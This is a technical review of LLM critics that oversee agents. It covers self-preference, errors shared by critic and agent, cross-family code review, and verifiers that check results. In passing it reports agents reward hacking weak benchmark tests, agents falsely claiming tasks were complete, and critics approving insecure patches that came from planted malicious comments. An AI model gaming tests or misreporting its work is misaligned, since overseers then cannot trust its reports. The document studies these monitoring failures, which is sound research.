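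In a pool from several models, the bonus can also change which attempt wins. If another model's attempt deserves 7.8, it should beat an attempt by the critic's own model that deserves 7.5, but the bonus raises the 7.5 to 8.0. When the deserved scores are more than half a point apart, the bonus doesn't change the winner. In the Terminal-Bench test of LLM-as-a-Verifier, all the attempts came from one model, so a uniform preference couldn't have affected the choice. In the SWE-bench Verified test, one of the three agents was a Gemini model like the critic, and a preference for its own family could have led the critic to choose wrongly in some cases.

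A critic's preference for familiar approaches can affect its choice even when a single agent produced every attempt, because some attempts are more familiar than others. Suppose a failed attempt takes the agent's usual approach and deserves 7.2, while a successful one takes an unusual approach and deserves 7.5. If the critic adds 0.6 for the familiar approach and 0.1 for the unusual one, the failed attempt scores 7.8 and the successful one 7.6. This preference can help when the agent usually succeeds, because the typical attempt is probably correct and choosing it works rather like a majority vote. On tasks where the agent usually fails, the same preference works against the rare success.

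### Tests on agents' own actions

Few studies have yet tested self-preference in agents' work, and none described here covers long trajectories with a full set of controls. The test by Khullar and colleagues was the closest to how developers use critics. They asked ten models to rate software patches and tool actions, changing only where the action appeared in the conversation. In one version, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the others, the model had just produced the action and rated it either in the same response or in its next one.

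GPT-5 was worse at telling its working patches from its faulty ones when it rated them in the conversation where it wrote them. In a new conversation, a working patch scored above a faulty one with probability 0.99. The probability fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patch in the response after the one containing it, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same response. Ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones, so the bias could change the order even among a single agent's attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the critic of GPT-5's patches, the probability stayed at 0.99 in both positions. Another test used patches with security flaws that the model had introduced by following malicious comments planted in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

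The value of 0.99 suggests that these patches were unusually easy to judge, since the patch critic that Iyengar tested reached only 0.75 to 0.79. The model also wrote each patch in one step, whereas an agent normally takes many actions. The experiment compares the same action in two positions, so it measures something slightly different from a critic's preference for its own work over another's.

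Stating the author's name in the prompt made little difference in these tests, typically less than half a point out of ten. The effect was similar in size to that in the experiment with story elements (about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale here, compared with 0.43 on a seven-point scale), so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because the effect of position was much larger.

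*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) controls for differences in quality by comparing critics' scores for tool use with those of a program that checks the same thing. GPT-5.4 overrated its own tool calls by an average of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its errors for four other models ranged from −0.024 to +0.034, so overall it did not favour its own work. On one of the four measures, whether the calls came in the right order, it overrated its own work by 0.172 and the other models' by at most 0.008. This may be a real preference, but one unusual result is more likely to occur by chance when there are several measures.

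*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports a more consistent pattern in conversations where agents handle customer complaints. All four critics scored agents from their own model family higher than the other critics did, and none favoured another family as much. The effect was smallest for GPT-5. Comparing critics removes differences in strictness, but it can't show which critic was right without an independent measure of how well the agents handled the complaints.

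A direct test on trajectories would need at least two models, each acting both as agent and as critic. Suppose they accept failed trajectories at these rates:

| Critic | Failures by agent A accepted | Failures by agent B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30% |
| Model B | 50% | 40% |

If models A and B are both ten points more lenient with A's failures than with B's, A's failures are probably just harder to detect. Only a difference between the two models' gaps would point to self-preference. Andrade and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison, in which the gaps differ by only two points. However, both critics are Gemini models, so the comparison would not reveal a preference that they share.

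The experiment should use tasks on which both agents failed, run both agents in the same setup, and give each trajectory to the critics in a new conversation that doesn't name the agent. Testing selection as well would require tasks on which only A succeeded and tasks on which only B did. Repeating the experiment without the agents' written reasoning would show how much the critics rely on style, and repeating it with false author labels would show the effect of telling them who the author is. Counting criticisms would not be enough. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of critiques of agent steps, compares how often critics find fault with agents from their own family and from other families, but a lower count could also mean that those agents made fewer mistakes.

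### Refinement over several rounds

Chae and colleagues cite *Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, for the finding that when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work (self-refinement), its preference for that work grows.

This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise its own work. Suppose that in each round the model rewrites a draft to fit its preferences slightly better, without improving the quality. It rates the new version 0.2 points higher and keeps it for that reason. After five rounds, the rating has risen by a full point, but an outside measure of quality would show no improvement.

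The form of the conversation may add to this. In many refinement systems, each draft appears in the model's own earlier response, which is where Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings. The same is true of terminal agents that check a solution before submitting it, although they can also run tests to get new evidence. Developers can avoid the problem by copying the task and the draft into a new conversation for review. This takes more computation because the system can't reuse what it computed for the earlier conversation.

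### Hiding the author

If recognition causes self-preference, disguising the author should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each model chose an answer and explained it, then compared its own answer with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of comparisons, but was the winner in 66% according to the answer key. When a critic's own answer was wrong and the other was right, critics were more likely to choose an answer if they also identified it as their own (correlation 0.63).

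Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the critic's own explanation with synonyms. Critics recognised their work less often and chose the correct answer more often, but the improvement was modest:

| Critic | Correct choice when its own answer is wrong | After replacing two words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
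| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Mahbub and Feng checked whether the new words had made the explanations worse. They gave the same altered answers to critics that had not written them, and those critics changed their preferences much less. People who compared 500 altered explanations with the originals found no difference in quality.

A stronger disguise, in which the critic paraphrased the other model's answer into its own style, instead made the critic favour its own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles match, the critic chooses the answer it agrees with. Rewording can't remove that kind of preference without changing what the answer says. Some of the measured preference may not be self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for hard questions to this test, two small models showed no surplus for their own wrong answers, and Llama 4 Scout's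 preference of 35.3% shrank to a surplus of 6.5 points.

Restyling the critic's own code also helped with short programs. Mahbub and Feng paired each of two Llama critics with six other models and looked at cases where the critic's program was faulty and the other model's was correct. After restyling, the critics chose the correct program more often in eight of the twelve pairings and equally often in the other four. Overall, they also recognised their own code less often, though results varied between pairings. The largest gain was for Llama 3.3 70B against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where correct choices rose from 22.7% to 54.5% while recognition stayed at about 14%, but this pairing included only a small number of programs.

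Two other remedies leave the text unchanged. Yang and colleagues had critics choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across the four models they tested, though one model's drop of 69.9% accounts for much of that average. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of several models, which weakened each model's preferences.

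Disguising a whole trajectory would be harder than disguising an answer. A separate model could reword the agent's reasoning, but changing commands, code or error messages might hide evidence the critic needs. Even restyling short programs changed the output in about 2% of cases, which Mahbub and Feng discarded. A developer could leave out the reasoning and show the critic only actions and results, as Andrade and colleagues did for other reasons. Removing names and reviewing the work in a new conversation is even simpler and leaves the record intact.

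## Errors the critic shares with the agent

Hiding the author of a trajectory doesn't help when the critic accepts a wrong result because it would have made the same mistake. Suppose an agent must write a new query that reproduces a slow query's output. The agent takes this to mean the same rows in any order, but the hidden test also compares the order. A critic that reads the instruction the same way will check that the rows match and approve the query. It would approve the same query from any other agent, so the error doesn't depend on the critic recognising or favouring the agent's work. The error can occur even when the critic and the agent come from different developers.

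*Shared errors* of this kind raise the chance that the critic accepts a trajectory, given that the agent has failed. That chance is the critic's false positive rate (FPR) for the agent, which also reflects how lenient the critic is in general. To separate the two effects, let q be the share of the agent's failures that come from a mistake the critic would make too. If the critic accepts those failures with probability m and all other failures with probability n, then

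FPR = q·m + (1 − q)·n.

Suppose the critic accepts a failed trajectory with probability m = 0.9 when it shares the agent's mistake and n = 0.2 when it does not. If it shares the mistake in 60% of one agent's failures and 20% of another's, its false positive rate (FPR) is 62% for the first agent and 34% for the second. The rates differ even though the critic applies the same standard to both agents and has no preference for either.

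Agreement bias corresponds to a high n. Using a different model as the critic lowers q only if that model makes different mistakes from the agent, and its n may be higher. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4.1 Mini rejected fewer of a Gemini agent's failures than the agent's own model did, so switching model families does not by itself guarantee that the critic will catch more failures.

### Why a second opinion may add little

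A developer might ask two critics and accept only what both approve. If each critic accepts a failed trajectory with probability f, and r is the correlation between their verdicts on failed trajectories, the probability that both accept is

f² + r·f(1 − f).

The first term is the probability for two independent critics, and the second is what their correlation adds. The table uses f = 0.4. The precision values also depend on three assumptions: each critic accepts 90% of successes, their verdicts on successes have the same correlation, and the agent succeeds half the time.

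| Correlation | Failures both accept | Successes both accept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 81% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 85.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 69% |

With a correlation of 1, the second critic always repeats the first one's verdict, so the precision is that of a single critic.

Some failures leave no trace in the record of a trajectory, so any critic that reads only the record will miss them. Two critics can therefore agree without sharing a mistake in the sense above. Replacing one of them with a model from another family lowers the correlation between their errors only for failures that some models can detect and others can't.

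A second critic can also be worth adding even if it is worse on its own. When the two critics accept failures at different rates, f₁ and f₂, the formula for the share of failures that both accept becomes f₁f₂ + r·√(f₁(1 − f₁)·f₂(1 − f₂)). Suppose the first critic has an FPR of 0.4. If the second critic is another call to the same model, with a correlation of 0.95, both accept 39% of failures. If it is a more lenient model from another family, with an FPR of 0.6 but a correlation of only 0.3, both accept 31%.

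The correlation of 0.95 is realistic for repeated calls, since the votes in the Qwen3 juries agreed about as closely. Averaging repeated calls can make the critic worse, because it reduces noise but leaves systematic error in place. Suppose a failed attempt deserves 6 out of 10 and the pass mark is 7, but a shared misreading makes the critic's scores centre on 8, with a standard deviation of 2 between calls. The critic then rejects the attempt only when noise pulls its score below the pass mark. A single score exceeds the pass mark about 69% of the time, while the average of sixteen scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5, exceeds it about 98% of the time.

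Much of a critic's error seems to persist across repeated scorings. In the LLM-as-a-Verifier experiments by Kwok and colleagues, the successful trajectory's average lead after sixteen scorings was still only about 0.8 times the standard deviation of that lead across pairs. Noise between calls probably explains little of the spread that remains after so many scorings.

### The same model, a sibling or another family

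Lu and colleagues compared self-, same-family and cross-family verification using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main comparison covers 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The solvers answered questions from nine benchmarks, and the verifiers reasoned in writing before judging each answer correct or incorrect. For each verifier, Lu and colleagues calculated one result for its own answers, an average over answers from other models in its family, and an average over answers from all other families.

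Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when the verifier came from a different family. The differences were clearest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

Models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate verifiers overall. But they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Larger models rejected fewer correct answers but often accepted a larger share of wrong ones, for instance when DeepSeek models judged answers from other DeepSeek models.

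Shared errors would produce these results, but the three averages differ in more than family. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong solver, whereas many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker and make mistakes that are easier to detect. The possible verifier gain is also smaller when the solver is usually right. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.3 gains 26 points on a solver that is right half the time, but only 10 points on one that is right 85% of the time. To isolate the effect of family, each verifier would have to judge its own answers and those of an equally accurate solver from another family.

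Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They used a separate model to convert each solution into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then measured how closely two models' embeddings for the same problem aligned in direction, and averaged the result over all problems. The twelve models gave 24 pairs within families and 108 across them. In both groups, a verifier was more likely to accept wrong answers from a solver whose solutions resembled its own. Verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose for pairs from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear pattern.

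This is better evidence than the family averages, because similarity varies even among pairs from different developers. But an embedding reflects wording and method as well as mistakes, so the verifiers may have favoured familiar solutions rather than repeated the solver's errors. Ability may also play a part, since two strong models often write similar solutions because both are correct. Lu and colleagues got results in the same direction when they measured how predictable the solver's text was to the verifier, though they prefer the embeddings because some text is easy for any model to predict.

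They next compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When checking their own answers, both families rejected fewer correct answers after training, but they accepted more wrong ones and gained less from verification. Qwen3 models also became worse at verifying other models in their family. Both families became better at verifying models from other families, and Qwen3 improved more.

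The training changed the solver as well as the verifier, so the earlier difficulty returns. When Qwen3 judged its own answers after training, it was judging a much stronger solver. Lu and colleagues also count a model before and after post-training as separate families, so some of their cross-family pairs are close relatives. The DeepSeek-R1 models in this size range are likewise Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output. If close relatives share many errors, counting them as separate families would make the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

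None of the nine benchmarks involves an agent. An agent's trajectory also contains output from the environment, which neither the agent nor the critic wrote. An error message can reveal a mistaken belief that the two models share, so shared errors may matter less for trajectories. But the environment seldom reveals a misread instruction, because the commands that follow from the misreading may all run without an error.

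### Whether models that check themselves gain less from a second check

Lu and colleagues have a simpler explanation for why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained little from self-verification. These models often check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check finds few errors that the first one missed.

Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in 100 problems and can spot 25 of them on rereading. If it doesn't reread while solving, it submits 40 wrong answers and a separate check catches 25, giving an FPR of 37.5%. If it rereads and corrects those 25 while solving, it submits only 15 wrong answers, and the separate check misses all 15. The FPR rises to 100% and the separate check no longer improves results, although the model is no worse at checking. This would also explain why reasoning training raises the FPR in self-verification. A critic from another model family could still help if it can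 detect some of the remaining 15.

To test the idea, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The counts fit the explanation but support it only weakly, because a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake and the comparison involves only four families. The two families with high counts also had more training in reasoning and were usually more accurate, which left fewer errors for any critic to catch.

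DeepSeek's own solutions would allow a closer test, because about a quarter of them contain none of the phrases. If the explanation is right, a second check should improve those solutions more than the others, after controlling for problem difficulty. An experiment could also stop a model at its first answer, before it has reread anything, and then ask it to check that answer.

In Luo and colleagues' replays of terminal agents, the agents' first checks exposed about six in ten wrong solutions, so reasoning models can find many of their own mistakes when they haven't already looked for them. But those agents could run commands, while Lu and colleagues' verifiers could only reason.

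If earlier self-checking is the main cause, a separate call to the same model is mostly redundant and does not show a bias towards the model's own work. The developer would still have a problem, because the mistakes left after self-checking are the ones this model can't detect.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A critic from another family helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

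| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Models from different developers may therefore still be related.

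Two models agreed on more errors if they came from the same company or if both were accurate. On Helm, the agreement rate was about 2 points higher for two models from the same company and 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, while a shared company added 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. It isn't clear from these data whether a developer should worry more about choosing a critic related to the agent or about choosing another strong model.

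Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors affect a judge that style cannot influence. They used one model's answers as the answer key and marked another model correct whenever the two agreed. The judge's false-positive rate was the chance that it was also wrong, multiplied by the chance that it chose the same wrong answer. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the other model gets wrong, the 60% agreement on Helm when both are wrong gives a false-positive rate of 30%, compared with 17% if wrong answers were random. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they often marked wrong.

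Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their measure counts only the agreement beyond what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

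Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 65.3% of the questions. If they agree on 75% instead, κ is 0.28. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option. Two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions therefore count as similar, although their final choices differ.

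Goel and colleagues asked 39 models 8,707 questions, each in a multiple-choice and a free-text version. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges, nine models from four families, then graded the free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen2.5 7B had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

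Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The remaining correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with 32 billion or more. The weaker correlation in larger judges seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models accept more of their own family's wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' control for accuracy may explain the difference, since without it a strong model's closest relatives are also solvers whose mistakes are hard to detect.

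The judges read free text, so the result could reflect shared style as well as shared errors. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To establish a cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

Another analysis sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, the errors of a critic and an agent from different families will become less independent as both models improve.

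This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies are not fully independent because both use answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of four-option questions, and two models make mistakes independently. If each model knows the true answer to 60% of the questions, they give the same answer on about 35% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each knows the answer to 92%, they give the same answer on about 76% of them. Strong models make few real mistakes, so in most cases where the key marks both wrong, both are right and the key is wrong. Checking the key for the questions that most strong models are marked wrong on would show how much this matters.

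### Evidence that the agent's own model can help

A critic can catch mistakes that the same model made as an agent. With Self-Grounded Verification, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught some of its own, such as buying a product without comparing prices. The necessary knowledge was in the model both times, but the model used it only when it was prompted to describe the task first. In the formula above, q therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

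This remedy can't supply information that is missing from the model. If Gemini's description had been based on the false assumption that the site lists products by price, it would have left out the sorting step, and the critic would have approved the same purchases as before.

LLM-as-a-Verifier is the best-known recent success for a critic from a different model family from the agent's. By choosing among five attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench by 3.4 points. In the method's first release, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that the same critic raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 81.8% to 86.4% in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and cheaper than either agent, so a critic can be useful without matching the agent's ability. But both gains are measured against using no critic, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude would have chosen better or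 worse among its own attempts.

There is also evidence that different agents fail on different tasks. GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts at seven Terminal-Bench tasks. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every agent on the benchmark's leaderboard, only one task remained unsolved. Some of that difference comes from having many more attempts, which would have helped GPT-5.5 alone as well. And even if another agent can solve a task that GPT-5.5 can't, its model might not notice what is wrong with GPT-5.5's attempt.

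### Code review by another family

In April 2026, GitHub released an experimental reviewer for its terminal coding agent, Copilot CLI, on the assumption that models from different families make different enough errors to usefully check each other. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review*, the reviewer, called Rubber Duck, runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when the agent is one of Anthropic's Claude models. It reviews the work after the agent drafts a plan, after it makes a complex code change, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. It returns a short list of concerns, such as unsupported assumptions, overlooked cases and conflicts with other code. The agent can also ask for a review when it is stuck, and so can the developer.

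In one of GitHub's examples, the agent proposed a scheduler that would exit as soon as it started, without running any jobs. In another, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, so three of four search categories disappeared without an error message. In a third, new code stopped writing a value to a database while three other files still read that value.

GitHub reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet with the Rubber Duck reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus. The gain in points depends on the size of that gap; if Opus led by four points, the reviewer added about three. On tasks that involve at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the reviewer, and on the hardest tasks 4.8% higher. GitHub identified the hardest tasks over three trials. If it chose them by Sonnet's results in those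 same trials, some of the 4.8% could be chance, because tasks chosen for an agent's poor results will usually look easier the next time.

These figures are the company's own, and they don't isolate the effect of using a reviewer from a different model family. Sonnet with Rubber Duck used more computation than Sonnet alone, and the reviewer examined the work in a separate call with a narrow assignment. A second Claude model could have reviewed the work in the same way. GPT-5.4 may also be better than Sonnet at finding bugs. The three examples are real faults, but they don't show that Claude would have missed them in a new conversation.

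### Code review by the same family

Anthropic has Claude review code that Claude wrote. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the process for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. Before a change reaches the team, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a new conversation. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. The system posts a finding only if enough of them agree (@IT, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a summary in the Japanese trade press). A separate security review follows, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change.

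Reviewing in a new conversation avoids the inflated ratings that Khullar and colleagues found when a model judged its own work in the conversation that produced it. It doesn't remove mistakes that Claude would make in any conversation. The vote doesn't either, because it can only discard findings and so can't recover a bug that all the searching agents missed.

Searching in parallel helps with bugs that an agent sometimes finds and sometimes misses. Suppose Claude never notices 20% of the bugs and notices each of the rest 75% of the time. One Claude reviewer would find 60% of all bugs and five would find almost 80%, but even a hundred would find no more than 80%. A different model that noticed half of the remaining 20% would add ten percentage points.

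From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. Osmani, Lunt and Wang use reverts and incidents as a guardrail because both should rise if the review misses too much. The figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how often Claude misses its own errors in review. The process also includes automatic tests, releases to employees first, and human approval for risky changes, any of which could have reduced reverts. The changes may also have become simpler on average. A revert requires someone to notice the fault, so a change with an undiscovered bug counts as a success. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth.

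A developer who writes as paddo objected that every reviewer in this process is Claude. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

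These logs come from one person's projects, and paddo calls them a signal rather than a benchmark. Some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews, and a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases. Claude also did not do a second review for comparison, so it is unknown how many of these bugs it would have found on another try.

paddo's repeated runs of the agents are more informative about lasting errors. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction at all four effort settings, and Claude Sonnet never did so in 80 runs. On another change, every model failed, whichever company had made it. They are selected examples, but they fit a mixture of errors in which some belong to one model and others are common to all.

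### Separating family from extra computation

Neither Rubber Duck nor Anthropic's process isolates the effect of model family, because neither company reports a comparison in which only the family changes. Such a comparison could give every critic the same failed and successful trajectories, the same prompt and the same amount of computation. One critic would be the agent's own model in a new conversation, and another would be a model from a different family with a similar score on the same tasks. In a further group of attempts, the agent would spend that computation on its own work without a critic, to test whether reviewing is a good use of it.

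The most important trajectories are the failures that the agent's own model has already accepted. Suppose it accepts 40 of 100 failures. On a second pass, the same model rejects 2 of those 40, and a model from another family rejects 12. Asking twice then accounts for 2 of the 12 rejections, and the change of family accounts for the other 10. The developer also has to count the successful trajectories that each model rejects on the second pass, because a stricter critic would catch more failures whatever its family.

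The comparison should also include a stronger model from the agent's own family. If Claude Opus caught as many of Sonnet's mistakes as GPT-5.4 does, Rubber Duck's advantage would come from using a stronger model as the reviewer, and GitHub could get the same benefit without a second company's model.

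## Critics that check the result for themselves

Most of the critics described so far judge an agent by its record. A critic can also inspect what the agent delivered, such as the file, database or program left when the attempt ends. In the slow-query example, a critic that reads the record has to decide whether the agent's comparison was sound, while one that inspects the result can run the original query to the end on the original database and compare the two outputs. A record may show an agent typing a change into a document, but only the file on disk shows whether the change was saved. An agent's account of its work can also sway a critic that reads it.

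*VeriCUA* compares three ways of judging computer-use agents. A simple judge assesses the recorded observations in one model call. A generated program, which a model writes for each task, inspects the state of the machine. VeriCUA first explores the machine, then writes the requirements, and then reads files, databases and the screen until it has settled each requirement or used up its budget. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts accepted, then the share of failed attempts accepted. Undecided attempts count as rejected.

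| Benchmark | Simple judge | Generated program | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 69.7% / 15.4% | 84.8% / 16.9% | 87.9% / 7.7% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 75.0% / 27.9% | 78.1% / 25.9% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 60.0% / 24.8% | 72.5% / 21.7% | 60.0% / 5.4% |

On OSWorld, a critic's acceptance multiplies the odds that the agent succeeded by 2.7 for the simple judge, 3.0 for the generated program and 5.1 for VeriCUA. Access to the machine's state therefore helped little by itself. The generated programs sometimes checked the wrong place because the model wrote them without first exploring the machine. The agents and all three critics ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so VeriCUA reduced false acceptances without using another model family. It also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports that a task was complete.

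### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking among six model roles. One task from Terminal-Bench shows how they work together. The agent must write a function that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and its eigenvector v, and that runs faster than a reference written with the Python library NumPy. The result must satisfy Av = λv within a small tolerance. One agent sped up its function with a special formula for 2 × 2 matrices.

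The system first replays the agent's commands in the task's container and saves the final state. A model then breaks the record and the final answer into claims that a check could refute, such as a claim that the new function is faster than the reference. For each claim about a past event, the model has to cite a particular command and its result. It writes the claims before any check runs, so it can't adjust them to fit the evidence.

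Another model writes the requirements for the finished work. It sees the task statement and some information about the starting state, but not the record, the claims or the delivered files. The agent therefore can't lower the standard by, for instance, treating the tests it passed as the goal. A third model looks for a wrong result that would meet every requirement, or a correct result that would fail one. If an objection remains after four rounds of repairs, the system withholds a pass.

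For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another runs it in the saved environment, and another reviews whether the check was adequate and can have it rerun. In the eigenvalue task, the check tried 4,083 inputs and found a 2 × 2 matrix on which the agent's function failed. Two of the matrix's entries were about −5.4 × 10²³, so large that rounding erased a small difference the formula relied on. The second component of Av was 0.53, while that of λv was 0. NumPy's own routine handled the same matrix correctly.

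An ordinary program combines the reviewed results into one of five verdicts:

- *verified*, if every requirement holds on conclusive evidence;
- *supported*, if every requirement holds but some of the evidence is limited;
- *partial*, if every completed check succeeded but a necessary one was impossible to run;
- *unverified*, if a check crashed, for example, or if all the evidence comes from the agent's record;
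- *refuted*, if there is a conclusive counterexample to a mandatory requirement.

The eigenvalue function was refuted, although it had passed the benchmark. The benchmark's correctness tests use only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test ignores the returned values. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The agent kept the formula even though its own stress test had exposed a failure on a 2 × 2 matrix, but that could be carelessness rather than an attempt to exploit the tests. Sun and colleagues describe only this case in detail, so it is little evidence of how often solutions that pass the benchmark are wrong.

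### The selection test

Sun and colleagues tested the method on recorded attempts that Kwok and colleagues had released, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of attempt mattered on only the other 36. Both critics in the comparison ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Critic | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
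|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, reading the record | 74 | 24 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

The scoring rule makes the lead hard to interpret. A critic gets credit for a task if a successful attempt is among those it ranks first, even if failed attempts tie with it. A critic that gave all five attempts the same verdict would therefore score 36 out of 36. Agent-as-a-Verifier is bound to produce some ties, because any two verified attempts have both met every requirement. The paper describes the tie-breaking rule in two different ways, but neither separates such attempts. LLM-as-a-Verifier averages many scores, so it probably ties less often and benefits less from the scoring rule.

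Sun and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred. If eight of the 30 credited tasks had one successful and one failed attempt tied for first place, a system that had to submit one attempt per task would pick the successful one about four times, and the score would fall from 30 to about 26.

The baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Token probabilities aren't available for GPT-5.6 Luna, so LLM-as-a-Verifier had to use written scores, as it did in *Opera*. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash used token probabilities to choose among the same attempts, which were its own, it solved about 78 tasks, only two fewer than Agent-as-a-Verifier.

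Sun and colleagues attribute their method's lead to the baseline's tightly clustered scores, 77% of which lay between 0.45 and 0.55. But only the order of the scores affects the choice. The tournament's rule for splitting wins also keeps the scores close together.

A lead of six tasks could also be partly due to chance. If Agent-as-a-Verifier succeeded on six tasks where the baseline failed, and never the reverse, two equally good critics would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If the split was instead eight to two, the figure is 11%. Agent-as-a-Verifier also used far more computation, taking tens of minutes to check one attempt, while the baseline took seconds for each of about five comparisons per task.

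Such checks failed in three ways across Agent-as-a-Verifier's six misses. In two, it verified a failed attempt after checking it against something the agent itself had produced. One of these tasks was to recover a database, and the verifier used the agent's own repaired database as the standard, much as the agent with the slow query had relied on its altered copy. In two others, it refuted the only successful attempt because it read the task too literally. For example, it refuted one program for importing a standard Python module when the task had named only three others. In the last two, it couldn't perform the decisive check, in one case because the sandbox couldn't run the image model required.

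Sun and colleagues repeated some of the judgments with GPT-5.6 Terra in every role. Terra corrected two of Luna's errors on a task about ranking documents, including one where Luna had accepted the agent's own wrong ranking as evidence. But Terra also verified the faulty database and refuted the program with the extra import. Both models come from the same family, so the experiment can't show whether a model from another family would have made the same mistakes.

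### Checking while the agent works

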